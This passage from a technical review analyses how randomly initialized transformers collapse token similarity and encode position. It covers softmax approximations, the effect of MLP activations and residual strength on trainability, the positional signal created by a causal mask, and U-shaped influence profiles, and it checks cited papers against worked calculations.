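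Cowsik and colleagues keep the random scores but average the numerator and denominator of the softmax separately. They state that this is valid only if no single term dominates. When one does, the method overestimates concentration, because the average of a squared exponential includes rare, very large scores that a context of ordinary length almost never contains. For long contexts, their formula makes Y jump from 0 to 1 at β_c/√2, which would mean that attention switches directly from averaging all tokens to copying one. In the energy model, attention is still spread out at that β.

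The energy model treats extreme scores correctly but omits the corrections for finite contexts. The table compares the predicted similarity after one layer for 1,024 normalized tokens that start at ρ = 0.3, where β_c is 1.69. The last row is a rough estimate from directly summing the exponentials of 1,024 typical Gaussian scores.

| Treatment of the softmax | β = 0.12 | β = 1.3 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
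| Uniform weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separate averages | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Energy model, infinite context | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Direct estimate | 1.00 | about 0.85 | about 0.6 |

The values all agree at the β of a small GPT-2-style model. In the middle column, the energy model is closer to the estimate than the separate averages are, but it is still off by about 0.15. At β = 2, the two are about equally far from the estimate, one above it and one below. The direct estimate of Y at β = 2 is closer to 0.3 than to 0.155, and about half of a typical token's attention goes to a single other token. The formula therefore predicts which regime a layer is in better than it predicts the exact similarity near the threshold.

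Separate averages are the better choice for nearly orthogonal tokens at small β, which is the situation in the first layer of many untrained models. When ρ is 0, the energy model's formula for ρ′ comes to 0/0. Below β_c/2, the formula of Cowsik and colleagues simplifies to

```
Y ≈ e^(s²) / T
M ≈ e^(ρ·s²) / T
```

For exactly orthogonal tokens and GPT-2-style weights, s is 0.307 and ρ′ is e^(−0.094), or 0.91. These values hold at any context length because the tokens' shared average and the differences between their outputs both shrink as the context grows. Random tokens are not exactly orthogonal, and their small cosines, which both methods ignore, lower the similarity somewhat further. Even a little initial similarity raises ρ′ instead. If ρ starts at 0.014, the value for repeated words in real text, the first layer raises it to about 0.99.

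### The dominant eigenvalue

The spectrum of the attention matrix also helps explain the collapse. Each row of the matrix sums to one, so any vector with equal entries is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. This direction is the part that all tokens share. How much the layer shrinks the differences between tokens depends on the rest of the spectrum.

In *Mind the Gap*, Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) showed that for orthogonal tokens, the second-largest singular value of the attention matrix falls as 2σ/√T, where σ is the relative spread of the attention weights and T is the number of tokens. This singular value is the most the matrix can stretch any vector outside the dominant direction. The GPT-2-style model has a σ of about 0.31, which gives 0.02 at 1,024 tokens and 0.01 at 4,096, compared with 1 for the dominant direction. The gap widens with context length, and they call this "rank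 collapse in width" to distinguish it from collapse over many layers. Their proof treats the exponentials of the scores as independent, which is only approximately true in a real head because the scores in a row all use the same query vector.

They also tested untrained BERT-family encoders on sentences from their own abstract. As the context grew, the stable rank of the tokens' similarity matrix fell towards 1. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one, so it is 1 when only one singular value is nonzero. The effect persisted with LayerNorm and skip connections, and in TinyBERT, whose width of 312 is too small for all the tokens of a longer text to be orthogonal.

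The similarity matrix of a set of tokens can have a stable rank near 1 even when the tokens are not nearly identical. Exactly orthogonal tokens leave a GPT-2-style layer with a cosine similarity of 0.91 at every context length, but the stable rank of their similarity matrix approaches 1 as the context grows. Each of the smaller directions shrinks, but there are more of them, so together they keep about 9% of each output's squared length. Stable rank barely reflects this 9% because it squares the matrix's singular values, which are already squared lengths, and so gives the largest direction even more weight.

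Subtracting 1/T from every attention weight removes the dominant direction. Nait Saada and colleagues proved that the stable rank then grows in proportion to the context length instead of falling to 1. In deep networks, the change slowed collapse across layers but did not prevent it. Other large singular values appeared in the deeper layers, and removing them too brought little further benefit. Giorlandino and Goldt tested an equivalent change, subtracting the average value vector from each attention output. In preliminary experiments, 30-layer BERT-style models with this change trained successfully in settings where standard attention failed.

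When attention is nearly uniform, the average shared by all tokens makes up almost the entire attention output. For 1,024 tokens with a similarity of 0.3 and a β of 0.12, subtracting this average makes the output vectors dozens of times shorter. The remaining vectors point in different directions, but they add very little to the residual stream unless the model scales them up.

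## Adding MLPs, normalization and residual connections

An attention layer affects the model only by adding its output to the residual stream, so its effect on token similarity depends on the length of that output relative to the stream. The MLP then changes the similarity again, and normalization resets the lengths. Each of these steps has a short update for q and p, and combining them with the attention update gives q and p after a whole block.

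### ReLU raises similarity and tanh doesn't

Take two token vectors with normalized squared length 1 and cosine similarity ρ. A hidden unit of the MLP multiplies both by the same random weights, which gives two Gaussian numbers z₁ and z₂ with correlation ρ. The second matrix scales all inner products by the same factor, so the similarity after the MLP is

```
f(ρ) = E[ReLU(z₁) · ReLU(z₂)] / E[ReLU(z)²]
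```

The denominator is 1/2, because ReLU sets the negative half of a variable with variance 1 to zero. If the inputs are orthogonal, z₁ and z₂ are independent, so the numerator is the product of the means of ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂). Each mean is 1/√(2π), so the numerator is 1/(2π) and f(0) is 1/π, or about 0.32.

For other values of ρ, it helps to know how fast the numerator changes. By a standard identity for Gaussian variables, its derivative with respect to ρ is the average product of the two slopes. ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so this is the probability that z₁ and z₂ are both positive. For two vectors at an angle of arccos ρ, that probability is (π − arccos ρ)/(2π). Dividing by 1/2 gives f′(ρ) = (π − arccos ρ)/π, and integrating from f(0) = 1/π gives

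```
f(ρ) = (1/π) · ( √(1 − ρ²) + ρ · (π − arccos ρ) )
```

Giorlandino and Goldt take this formula from Cho and Saul's *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009). In a stack of ReLU layers with nothing in between, orthogonal inputs have a similarity of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. The similarity rises because ReLU outputs are never negative, so the hidden vectors of any two tokens share a positive average.

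Tanh is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so its average over a zero-mean Gaussian is zero. For orthogonal inputs, the numerator is then a product of two zeros, so the outputs are orthogonal too, as they are for every odd function.

More generally, the similarity after an activation function is a weighted average of 1, ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on, with weights that depend on the function. ReLU puts a weight of 1/π on the constant term. Odd functions use only the odd powers, none of which exceeds ρ when ρ is positive, so they can lower a positive similarity but never raise it. Tanh is odd, and how much it lowers the similarity depends on the size of its input. For small inputs, tanh is almost linear and barely changes ρ. For very large ones, it is almost a step from −1 to 1, and the similarity becomes (2/π) arcsin ρ, which lowers 0.5 to 0.33 and 0.9 to 0.71. An MLP with tanh and large weights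 can therefore make similar tokens less similar.

Random biases weaken this contrast because all tokens share them. They add the same amount to q and p, which creates some similarity even with tanh. Like ReLU, GELU is not an odd function and makes orthogonal inputs more similar.

Activation functions also affect the length of the vectors. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (Lesser and Chowdhury, 2026) sorts them by how the squared length changes in a deep MLP without normalization. At the critical weight scale, the squared length stays constant with ReLU, decays as one over the depth with tanh, and moves to a fixed nonzero value with GELU. These differences are much less important in a transformer because normalization resets the squared length before or after every MLP.

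### Residual addition and normalization

Some models multiply the residual stream by a strength α before they add a layer's output to it. The output comes from a fresh random matrix, so its inner products with the existing stream average to zero. The squared lengths and inner products therefore simply add:

```
q  ←  α² · q + q_layer
p  ←  α² · p + p_layer
```

The new similarity is an average of the stream's similarity and the layer output's similarity, weighted by their squared lengths.

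Normalization divides p by q and sets q to 1. This leaves the cosine similarity unchanged, but it determines how much weight the next layer's output has relative to the residual stream. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which makes little difference here because the entries of a wide random vector average close to zero.

For uniform attention, the residual update has a particularly simple consequence. Given normalized inputs with similarity ρ, the layer's output adds σ_v²ρ to both q and p, where σ_v² is the value matrix's weight variance times its number of inputs. The difference q − p, which measures how far apart the tokens are, gets nothing from attention. It follows that

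```
ρ/(1 − ρ)  is multiplied by  1 + σ_v² / (α² · q)
```

where q is the squared length of the stream before the addition. The longer the stream already is, the less an attention layer can do to it.

### One post-norm block by hand

Giorlandino and Goldt combine these updates into an algorithm for a post-norm block, the type that BERT uses. The algorithm takes β, the residual strengths α_A and α_M, and the variances of the value weights (σ_v²), MLP weights (σ_w²) and biases (σ_b²). The weight variances are again multiplied by the number of inputs.

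```
attention, residual addition, normalization
  β_c  ←  √( 2 / (q(q − p)) )
  Y    ←  max(0, 1 − β_c/β)
  q, p ←  σ_v²·(p + (q − p)·Y) + α_A²·q,   (σ_v² + α_A²)·p
  q, p ←  1,  p/q

MLP, residual addition, normalization
  q₁, p₁ ←  σ_w²·q + σ_b²,   σ_w²·p + σ_b²
  q₂, p₂ ←  (σ_w²/2)·q₁ + σ_b²,   (σ_w²/2)·q₁·f(p₁/q₁) + σ_b²
  q, p   ←  q₂ + α_M²·q,   p₂ + α_M²·p
  q, p   ←  1,  p/q
```

Each line computes both new values from the old ones. As an example, set the value variance to 1, the MLP weight variance to 2, the biases to zero and both residual strengths to 1, and assume uniform attention, so that Y = 0. The block then reduces to two steps:

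```
after attention:  ρ_A = 2ρ / (1 + ρ)
after the MLP:    ρ   = (ρ_A + 2·f(ρ_A)) / 3
```

If the tokens start out orthogonal, their average over an infinitely long context is the zero vector, so the first attention layer adds nothing. The MLP then adds to each token a vector with twice the squared length of the residual stream. These vectors have a similarity of 0.318, so the similarity between tokens after the first block is 2 × 0.318/3 = 0.212. In the second block, attention raises it to 0.424/1.212 = 0.350. The MLP outputs then have a similarity of f(0.350) = 0.513, which raises the similarity between tokens to (0.350 + 1.026)/3 = 0.459. In the third block, attention raises it to 0.629 and the MLP raises it to 0.675.

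Without the MLPs, orthogonal tokens would stay orthogonal in this idealized limit. ReLU introduces the initial similarity, which attention then amplifies. With these settings, each attention layer doubles ρ/(1 − ρ).

### Why pre-norm models collapse later

Because a pre-norm model doesn't normalize the stream itself, the stream gets longer with every layer, while the layers' outputs stay about the same size. The same settings then give:

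| After block | Post-norm similarity | Pre-norm similarity | Pre-norm q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 15.0 |
| 12 | 0.999 | 0.66 | 30.6 |

The difference comes from the attention multiplier. In the post-norm model, q is always 1 when attention adds its output, so the multiplier is 2 in every block. In the pre-norm model, the multiplier is 1 + 1/q, which falls from 1.33 in the second block to 1.04 in the twelfth.

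Alekseev worked out that, at great depth, the similarity in a pre-norm ReLU model with uniform attention still tends to 1, but the remaining distance 1 − ρ falls only as a power of the number of blocks. The exponent is attention's share of what a block adds to q once the tokens are nearly parallel, which is 1/3 in the example. Halving the remaining distance therefore takes eight times as many blocks, whereas a post-norm model near collapse halves it in one block. The exponent is also 1/3 for any ReLU model that uses the same weight standard deviation everywhere and an MLP four times as wide as the stream, because the weight scale cancels.

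But a pre-norm model can still reach high similarity in its first block if its embeddings are small. In the GPT-2-style model from earlier, the residual stream begins at q = 0.0004. Suppose the input is real text with a starting similarity of 0.014, and the model uses ReLU in place of GELU. If we ignore the causal mask and position embeddings, the first attention layer adds about 0.0014 to both q and p in a 1,024-token context. That is more than three times the initial q, and it raises the similarity to 0.78. The first MLP raises it to 0.81. With GPT-2's original, smaller output matrices, the similarity is 0.14 after attention and 0.38 after the MLP. A baseline computed for q = 1 would be badly wrong in either case.

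### Random BERT models on TinyStories

Giorlandino and Goldt tested the post-norm algorithm on randomly initialized BERT models of width 600 with ReLU activations. They passed 10 sequences of real text from TinyStories, rather than random tokens, through 10 random initializations of a 60-layer model (each BERT layer is a full block) and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens. The averages closely followed the predicted curves at several strengths of the attention residual. The predictions also matched a 12-layer model with β = 1.8, which is above the entropy collapse threshold. Because the test compared averages, it doesn't show how well the theory predicts the similarity of any particular pair.

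Running the algorithm over a grid of β and residual strengths gives what they call a trainability diagram. For the 60-layer model it has three regions:

- Entropy collapse, where β is above √2. The threshold is lowest in the first block, where the tokens are closest to orthogonal, so the diagram uses that value for the whole network.
- Rank collapse, where β is below √2 but the attention residual is too weak to keep the tokens apart over 60 blocks.
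- A trainable region with small β and a strong residual.

The residual strength matters so much because its effect compounds across blocks. These models had a value variance of 0.2, so at a residual strength of 1, attention multiplies ρ/(1 − ρ) by 1.2 in every block, or by about 56,000 over 60 blocks. At a strength of 2, the factor is 1.05 per block, or about 19 over 60 blocks.

Training results in all three regions matched the diagram's predictions. With small β, 60-layer models learned at residual strengths of 1.5 and 2 but failed at 1. With β = 1.8, models failed at all three strengths. Giorlandino and Goldt gave these models only 12 layers to rule out rank collapse as the cause. These runs support the existence of the regions but are too few to locate the boundaries precisely.

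Like the other authors in this section, Giorlandino and Goldt wanted to make deep networks trainable, not to explain what an interpretability researcher would find in an untrained model. But the ρ in their equations is the same cosine similarity that such a researcher measures, and the forward half of the calculation applies whether or not the network is later trained. Their tests of that half, unlike their training results, are therefore direct evidence about untrained representations.

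### Tokens as interacting particles

Cowsik and colleagues treat the tokens as particles moving through the space of activations, with layers as time steps. Attention pulls the particles together, while the MLP can pull them together or push them apart, depending on its weights. They analysed a pre-norm transformer with a single attention head and a two-layer tanh MLP without biases. To keep q from growing without limit, they multiplied each layer's output by α and the residual stream by √(1 − α²), which a standard transformer does not do.

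With this scaling, the lengths and similarities begin to converge to a fixed point after about five blocks. Parallel tokens always stay parallel, so complete collapse is one possible fixed point. Whether nearby tokens move towards it depends on the scale of the MLP weights, σ_w. At α² = 1/8, collapse was stable when σ_w was below about 2. Above that value, tanh separated the tokens faster than attention merged them, and they settled at equal angles to one another with a similarity below 1. Cowsik and colleagues call these the ordered and chaotic phases, by analogy with the regimes that Poole and colleagues found in fully connected networks.

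In simulations with 16 blocks and 256 tokens, the equations predicted the average lengths and angles well in both phases, including before the lengths and angles reached the fixed point, even though the width was only 64. The angles spread out with depth, and 1 − ρ looked roughly log-normal in later blocks, so a typical pair can differ from the average. Giorlandino and Goldt reproduced the transition in a 200-block model with tanh, in which the tokens stayed distinct throughout if the MLP weights were large.

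Two exponents summarize the dynamics near collapse. The angle exponent λ_a is the logarithm of the factor by which one block changes 1 − ρ when the tokens are nearly parallel. The post-norm example above halves 1 − ρ, so its angle exponent is ln ½, or −0.69. The exponent is negative in the ordered phase and positive in the chaotic phase. When it is zero, the tokens approach collapse much more slowly, and the remaining distance falls as one over the depth.

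The gradient exponent λ_g describes how the derivative of the output with respect to the input changes with depth. The derivative's squared size scales roughly as e^(λ_g L) over L blocks, so gradients explode when λ_g is positive and vanish when it is negative.

In a plain fully connected network, both exponents change sign at the same weight scale, so there are two phases. A transformer has four, because attention affects the two exponents differently. A uniform attention layer averages out differences between tokens but preserves any change that all tokens share, so gradients can grow even as tokens become more similar. Consistent with this, Cowsik and colleagues found that λ_g reaches zero at smaller MLP weights than λ_a does.

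The formulas closely predicted the measured angle exponents across a wide range of settings. They also predicted the gradient exponents well, except when attention was strong, where the measurements were noisy. A causal mask breaks the symmetry that the equations assume. Adding one generally increased both exponents, but they still varied with the settings in the same overall way.

They then trained 16-block transformers to classify photographs of food from the Food-101 dataset, varying α and σ_w. Each model's lowest test loss tended to be higher when either exponent was further from zero. Some models with only one exponent near zero still did badly. A simple formula based on the larger of the two exponents' weighted absolute values closely predicted the final test loss until the loss reached about 4.6, the level of random guessing.

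Two exponents computed before training predict a surprising amount about its outcome. Cowsik and colleagues conclude that setting both to zero is necessary and sufficient for a low test loss. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one dataset, one depth and one learning rate, especially since the weights in the formula were fitted to the same runs it was predicting. The result also doesn't imply that the initial geometry survives in the trained model, because an initialization can make learning easy and then be overwritten by what the model learns.

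Both exponents are close to zero when α is small. This helps explain the common practice of scaling layer outputs by about one over the square root of the depth. A model scaled this way changes its tokens only a little in each block, so it keeps more of the embeddings' original geometry at initialization.

### Correlated inputs and dropout

The equations so far assume no dropout. Kedia and colleagues derived closed-form means, variances and correlations that account for dropout, both for each component of a transformer and for the gradients. Their formulas also account for correlated input tokens and the nonzero mean that ReLU produces.

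For an MLP block without dropout, their formula for the similarity is

```
1/π + ρ/2 + (1/2 − 1/π) · ρ²
```

This approximation keeps the constant and linear coefficients of f(ρ) and puts all the remaining weight on ρ². It stays within 0.01 of the exact map for positive similarities and is easier to use by hand.

Dropout at a rate of 0.1 sets a random tenth of each token's entries to zero and divides the rest by 0.9. Because different entries are zeroed in different tokens, the average inner product between two tokens stays the same. Each squared length grows by a factor of 1/0.9, so the cosine similarity falls by a tenth. Dropout therefore makes tokens differ even if attention gives them all the same output.

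Dropout is enough to prevent complete rank collapse. If we add dropout of 0.1 to each layer's output in the post-norm example, the similarity settles at about 0.80 instead of going to 1. Kedia and colleagues also found in simulations that it levels off below 1. But researchers normally turn dropout off when they record activations, so it doesn't prevent collapse in a step-0 model run this way.

Kedia and colleagues also checked a trained 48-layer pre-norm model and found that q still grew almost linearly with depth after 100,000 training steps. This result concerns the overall size of activations, and training could rearrange their directions while leaving their size largely unchanged.

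Kedia and colleagues used the theory to design DeepScaleLM, an initialization that keeps the variance of activations and gradients under control at any depth. A 192-layer BERT-style model with 160 million parameters reached a perplexity of 12.9 this way, slightly better than the 13.2 of a standard 24-layer model with 336 million. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the correct token, so lower is better.)

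### Replacing LayerNorm with tanh

Some recent transformers replace LayerNorm with a function such as tanh(αh) or erf(αh), applied to every entry h of the residual stream at the input to each layer. Here α is a trainable scale, and both functions are S-shaped and run from −1 to 1. Alekseev calculated how this replacement affects the untrained model, assuming ReLU MLPs and uniform attention.

The squared length of the stream grows linearly with depth in both designs, but LayerNorm passes the cosine similarity ρ between tokens to the next layer unchanged, whereas tanh lowers it. As the stream grows, more entries lie in the flat parts of the tanh curve, and the similarity passed on approaches (2/π) arcsin ρ. This decrease eventually balances the increase from attention and ReLU, so the similarity settles below 1. For a model with the same weight standard deviation everywhere and an MLP four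 times as wide as the stream, solving Alekseev's equation gives a limit of about 0.66, compared with 1 for the corresponding LayerNorm model.

This apparent advantage comes with steeper gradient growth. Gradients grow as a power of depth with LayerNorm, and exponentially in the square root of depth with the tanh-like functions. In Alekseev's experiments with vision transformers on CIFAR-100, models with LayerNorm trained at every depth tested. Models with erf and a large α trained more slowly as they got deeper and eventually failed. With a smaller α, they failed only at greater depths. Alekseev ran each configuration only once, so the experiments show broad trends rather than exact limits.

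The gradient predictions were accurate on real images. In the middle and deep blocks of an untrained 128-block vision transformer, they were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured values, for both LayerNorm and erf. The fit was worst with large attention weights. With very small weights, the images' uneven similarities persisted into deeper blocks, and the tokens passed through more blocks before two numbers could describe them adequately.

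## Predicting positional structure under a causal mask

The equations for q and p are the same at every position in a sequence, but under a causal mask, attention averages over more vectors at later positions than at earlier ones. The lengths and angles of the activations therefore depend on position, even if the weights are random and the model has no positional embeddings.

### How averaging encodes position

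If the input vectors are normalized and orthogonal, and attention is exactly uniform over the visible tokens, then the output at position i is the mean of i orthogonal vectors. Each vector has weight 1/i, so the output's normalized squared length is i · (1/i²) = 1/i. The output's entries average to zero, so their variance is also 1/i.

Now compare positions i and j, where i is the earlier one. Their outputs have i vectors in common, which enter with weight 1/i in one and 1/j in the other. The inner product is therefore 1/j, and dividing by the two lengths gives

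```
cos(i, j) = (1/j) / √(1/i · 1/j) = √(i/j)
```

The cosine similarity is 0.995 between positions 100 and 101, and 0.5 between positions 100 and 400. It is also 0.5 between positions 1 and 4, because it depends only on the ratio of the two positions.

For a random pair of positions in a long sequence, the ratio i/j is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the cosine after one layer, √(i/j), averages 2/3. Each further attention layer averages the previous layer's outputs. With a = ln(j/i), the cosine becomes √(i/j) · (1 + a/2) after two layers and √(i/j) · (1 + a/2 + a²/12) after three, which average to 8/9 and 0.94. These values assume no normalization between layers. Normalizing after the first layer would lower the two-layer average from 8/9 to 5/6, because early vectors would no longer be longer and dominate the averages.

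*Transformers Are Born Biased* reports that when sequences of random Gaussian vectors pass through 12 self-attention blocks, within-sequence similarity rises towards 1 with depth, and rises faster for sequences of 16 tokens than for 512. Pure averaging doesn't predict this dependence on sequence length, but residual connections would explain it. The attention output has a smaller norm at later positions, while the token's own vector in the residual stream keeps its norm, so attention changes late tokens less. For a GPT-2-style model with a standard deviation of 0.02 for all weights, adding the first attention output to the stream gives an average similarity of about 0.65 with 16 tokens and 0.33 with 512.

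Real text changes the 1/i law because it repeats words. If the inputs have an average similarity of p, the squared length at position i is p + (1 − p)/i, which levels off at p instead of falling to zero. Kedia and colleagues' estimate gives p = 0.014 for word embeddings. At that value, the two terms are equal at about position 70, and the length varies little with position after the first few hundred tokens. The average cosine after one layer of pure averaging over 1,024 tokens is then about 0.90, compared with 0.99 without a mask.

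### Decoding position from frozen random models

The variance law comes from *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023), which investigates why GPT-type models can learn without positional embeddings while BERT-type models can't. In the paper's untrained model, with a width of 768 and a weight standard deviation of 0.02, the value and output matrices multiply the variance by 0.094, so the attention output has a variance of 0.094/i at position i. Without a mask, the variance would be the same at every position, and nothing in the activations would distinguish one position from another.

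To test whether the information is usable, they froze a randomly initialized 12-layer model and trained a small nonlinear probe to predict each token's position in a 512-token sequence. They fed the model freshly drawn Gaussian vectors instead of word embeddings, so the probe couldn't learn which words tend to appear at which positions. Always guessing the middle of the sequence would be wrong by 128 positions on average. The probe recovered position from the frozen activations, and was more accurate on deeper layers.

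The law also gives a rough idea of how precise such a probe can be. For random inputs at this width, the squared length of the first attention output varies by about 9% from one input to another, so an estimate of position is also uncertain by about 9%, or about 2 positions at position 20 and 45 at position 500. Chi and colleagues give a similar reason why later positions are harder to decode.

Information about position survives normalization, which gives every vector the same length but leaves the proportions of the residual stream unchanged. The token's own embedding has a variance of 0.0004, so it makes up 0.4% of the stream's squared length at position 1, half at position 236 and 68% at position 512. The rest is an average of the context that has passed through the value and output matrices. These matrices stretch some directions more than others, so a probe can estimate position from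 how much of a vector lies in the stretched directions.

Chi and colleagues give the variance of the attention scores as 0.0079, but this needs correcting because their own query and key variances imply 0.094, twelve times as much. The corrected value equals the one found earlier for GPT-2-style settings and is still small enough for attention to be nearly uniform. Their simulation results matched the 1/i law almost perfectly when the weight standard deviation was 0.002. At 0.2 the match was much worse, although the variance still fell with position.

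*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) proposes that the angles between tokens also carry position. Neighbouring tokens average almost the same set of vectors, so their outputs are more similar than those of distant tokens. For orthogonal inputs, the cosine between the outputs at positions i and j is √(i/j), where i ≤ j, so a token's position can be calculated from its cosine with the output at a known later position. If that cosine is 0.5 and the later position is 512, the token is at position 512 · 0.5², or 128.

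An adjacency score measures the effect. For each token, it gives the share of pairs of earlier positions in which the nearer position is more similar to the token. Random similarities score about 0.5, and a perfect ordering scores 1. The table shows the scores for untrained six-layer models on prompts of about 22 tokens, next to the β that their width of 384 implies.

| Weight standard deviation | β | Embeddings | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 6 |
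|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0009 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 8.7 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The entropy collapse threshold predicts the failure at 0.2. A β of 8.7 is far above √2, so neighbouring tokens no longer average the same vectors. Models without a causal mask showed no adjacency pattern either.

In the untrained models, the vector lengths were ordered almost as well as the angles, with scores of 0.90 to 0.99 after the first layer. Training disrupted the order of the lengths more than the order of the angles.

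The two papers seem to disagree about whether an untrained model has absolute positional information. When Zuo and colleagues trained probes on untrained models, raw activation vectors gave the worst results, and cosine similarity to the last token did much better. They conclude that a random model has relative but not absolute positional information. The disagreement may come from a difference in method. Their probe was trained on sequences of the digits 5 to 9 and tested on the digits 0 to 4, whose random embeddings point in unrelated directions. A probe on raw vectors can fit the directions of the training digits and then fail on the new ones, whereas cosine similarity doesn't depend on those directions. In the experiment of Chi and colleagues, training and test inputs came from the same distribution, and the probe was trained on far more examples. A failed probe on raw vectors therefore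 doesn't rule out positional information in an untrained model.

### The influence profile

A causal mask also determines how strongly each input position affects the final token's output. The influence profile measures this by the size of the derivative of that output with respect to each input vector. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculates it for a simplified transformer that has only uniform causal attention and residual connections. For four tokens, one attention layer is the matrix

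```
        1     0     0     0
M  =   1/2   1/2    0     0
       1/3   1/3   1/3    0
       1/4   1/4   1/4   1/4
```

where row i contains the weights with which token i averages the tokens before it and itself. In one layer, all four tokens have the same influence on token 4. In two layers, token 1 can reach token 4 through any of the tokens in between, and adding up the routes gives

```
1/4 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 0.52
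```

Token 4 contributes to its own output only by attending to itself twice, which gives it a weight of 1/4 · 1/4 ≈ 0.06. The last row of M² gives the weight of every token in that output.

A residual connection adds a token's input to the output of an attention layer. If α is the weight of attention relative to the residual stream, the matrix for one layer becomes N = (1 − α)I + αM, where I is the identity matrix. With equal mixing (α = 1/2), two layers give N² = (I + 2M + M²)/4.

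| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two attention layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers with residual mixing | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The causal mask increases the first token's influence because every other token can attend to it at every layer. The residual connection increases the last token's influence because it gives that token a direct route to its own output. Together, these effects make influence U-shaped across positions.

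For long sequences, Chowdhury replaces position j out of T with the fraction x = j/T. Tracing influence backwards from the last token, each attention step leads to a uniformly random position among those visible. After r steps, x is a product of r uniform random numbers, which has the density (ln 1/x)^(r−1)/(r−1)!. In a model with H layers, a route takes an attention step at some layers and the residual connection at the others, so r follows a binomial distribution. This gives the influence density

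```
(1 − α)^H · δ(1 − x)
  +  Σ  C(H, r) · α^r · (1 − α)^(H−r) · (ln 1/x)^(r−1) / (r−1)!
    r=1..H
```

where C(H, r) is the number of ways to choose r layers out of H. The first term is a spike at the last token, from the route that skips every attention layer. The second falls steadily from the first token towards the end.

Chowdhury presents the result as an explanation for the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models retrieve information less accurately from the middle of a long prompt than from either end. The formula only roughly matches this pattern, because its curve is lowest just before the last token and the right arm of the U is a single token. Chowdhury's description of the middle as a dead zone of order 1/(H − 1)! holds only without residual connections. With 24 layers and no residuals, the density halfway through the sequence is about 10⁻²⁶. With residuals and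 α = 0.1, it is 0.46, about half that of a flat profile.

The distribution of influence across tokens depends strongly on α. In a 24-layer model with 2,048 tokens and α = 0.1, the last token has about 350 times the influence of a token in the middle. With α = 1/2, the two have about the same influence, and the first token has most of the total. Getting from position 2,048 to position 1 takes about nine attention steps on average, and a typical route with α = 1/2 includes twelve.

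### The step-0 test on Qwen2

Chowdhury tested the formula on a randomly initialized Qwen2-0.5B with its complete architecture, including MLPs and normalization. This open model has 24 layers and a width of 896. A single backward pass from the sum of all output scores gave the size of the derivative at every position of a 2,048-token input. The measured profile had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the formula. Untrained GPT-2 models with 12 and 24 layers had U-shaped profiles too.

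A rank correlation is a weak test here because it compares only the order of the positions, and any curve that falls steadily and then jumps at the last token has nearly the same order. The Wasserstein distance of 0.02 is stronger evidence that the formula fits. It measures how much influence would have to move, and how far, to turn one profile into the other. But because α is fitted, the test doesn't show that the initial weight scale alone predicts the profile.

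Qwen2 uses rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Removing this encoding from the untrained model left the profile almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.99), as the theory predicts. A random query or key is equally likely to point in any direction, so rotating it doesn't change the distribution of its scores. Rotary encoding therefore favours no distance until training gives the queries and keys some structure.

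The untrained model's profile also did not depend on the content of the input. On sequences that joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the profile stayed smooth across the boundaries. The largest derivative was about 100 times the smallest. Chowdhury found the same broad U-shape in the pretrained model.

### Collapse onto the first token

Without residual connections, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as layers are added. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved this in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* for attention-only stacks with a causal mask and bounded weights. The result doesn't require uniform attention, because softmax gives every visible token a nonzero weight. Some influence therefore reaches the first token at every layer, and it stays there because the first token can attend only to itself. With uniform attention over 1,024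 tokens, the first token has 99.99% of the influence on the last one after 24 layers.

Other masks change where the influence goes or how fast it gets there. Wu and colleagues show that if each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, the collapse still ends at the first token of the sequence but takes more layers. If all the tokens in a prefix can attend to one another, the influence ends up spread over the whole prefix.

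Some position encodings do affect an untrained model. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the tokens. This penalty does not depend on the random weights, so it favours recent tokens even before training. Wu and colleagues estimate that the most influential token after t layers is about t/(e^m − 1) positions back, where m is the penalty per position. With 24 layers and the penalty of 0.8 used in their experiments, that is about 20 positions.

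The collapse theorem doesn't match the profiles of real models, which give recent tokens considerable influence. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute the gap to residual connections, as Chowdhury does, but they allow attention to have a different weight at each layer. They compute this weight from the lengths of the residual stream before and after the layer and the length of the attention output:

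```
λ = ( |stream after| + |attention output| − |stream before| ) / ( 2 · |stream after| )
```

At infinite depth, all influence collapses onto the first token if the sum of these weights over all layers is infinite. Later tokens keep some influence if the sum is finite. A constant α therefore only delays the collapse. The same is probably true of an untrained pre-norm model. Its residual stream grows as the square root of depth while the attention outputs stay about the same length, so λ falls roughly as one over the square root of depth, which is too slow for the sum to converge.

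Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their predictions with measured influence in ten pretrained models, using 256 tokens and up to three collections of text. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with a constant weight of one half, and 0.09 with the measured weights. This is good evidence that the balance between attention and the residual stream shapes the profile. It is not good evidence that the profile exists before training, because the weights λ came from trained models, as did the averaged attention patterns used for models with rotary encoding. Chowdhury makes this objection to an earlier version of the work.

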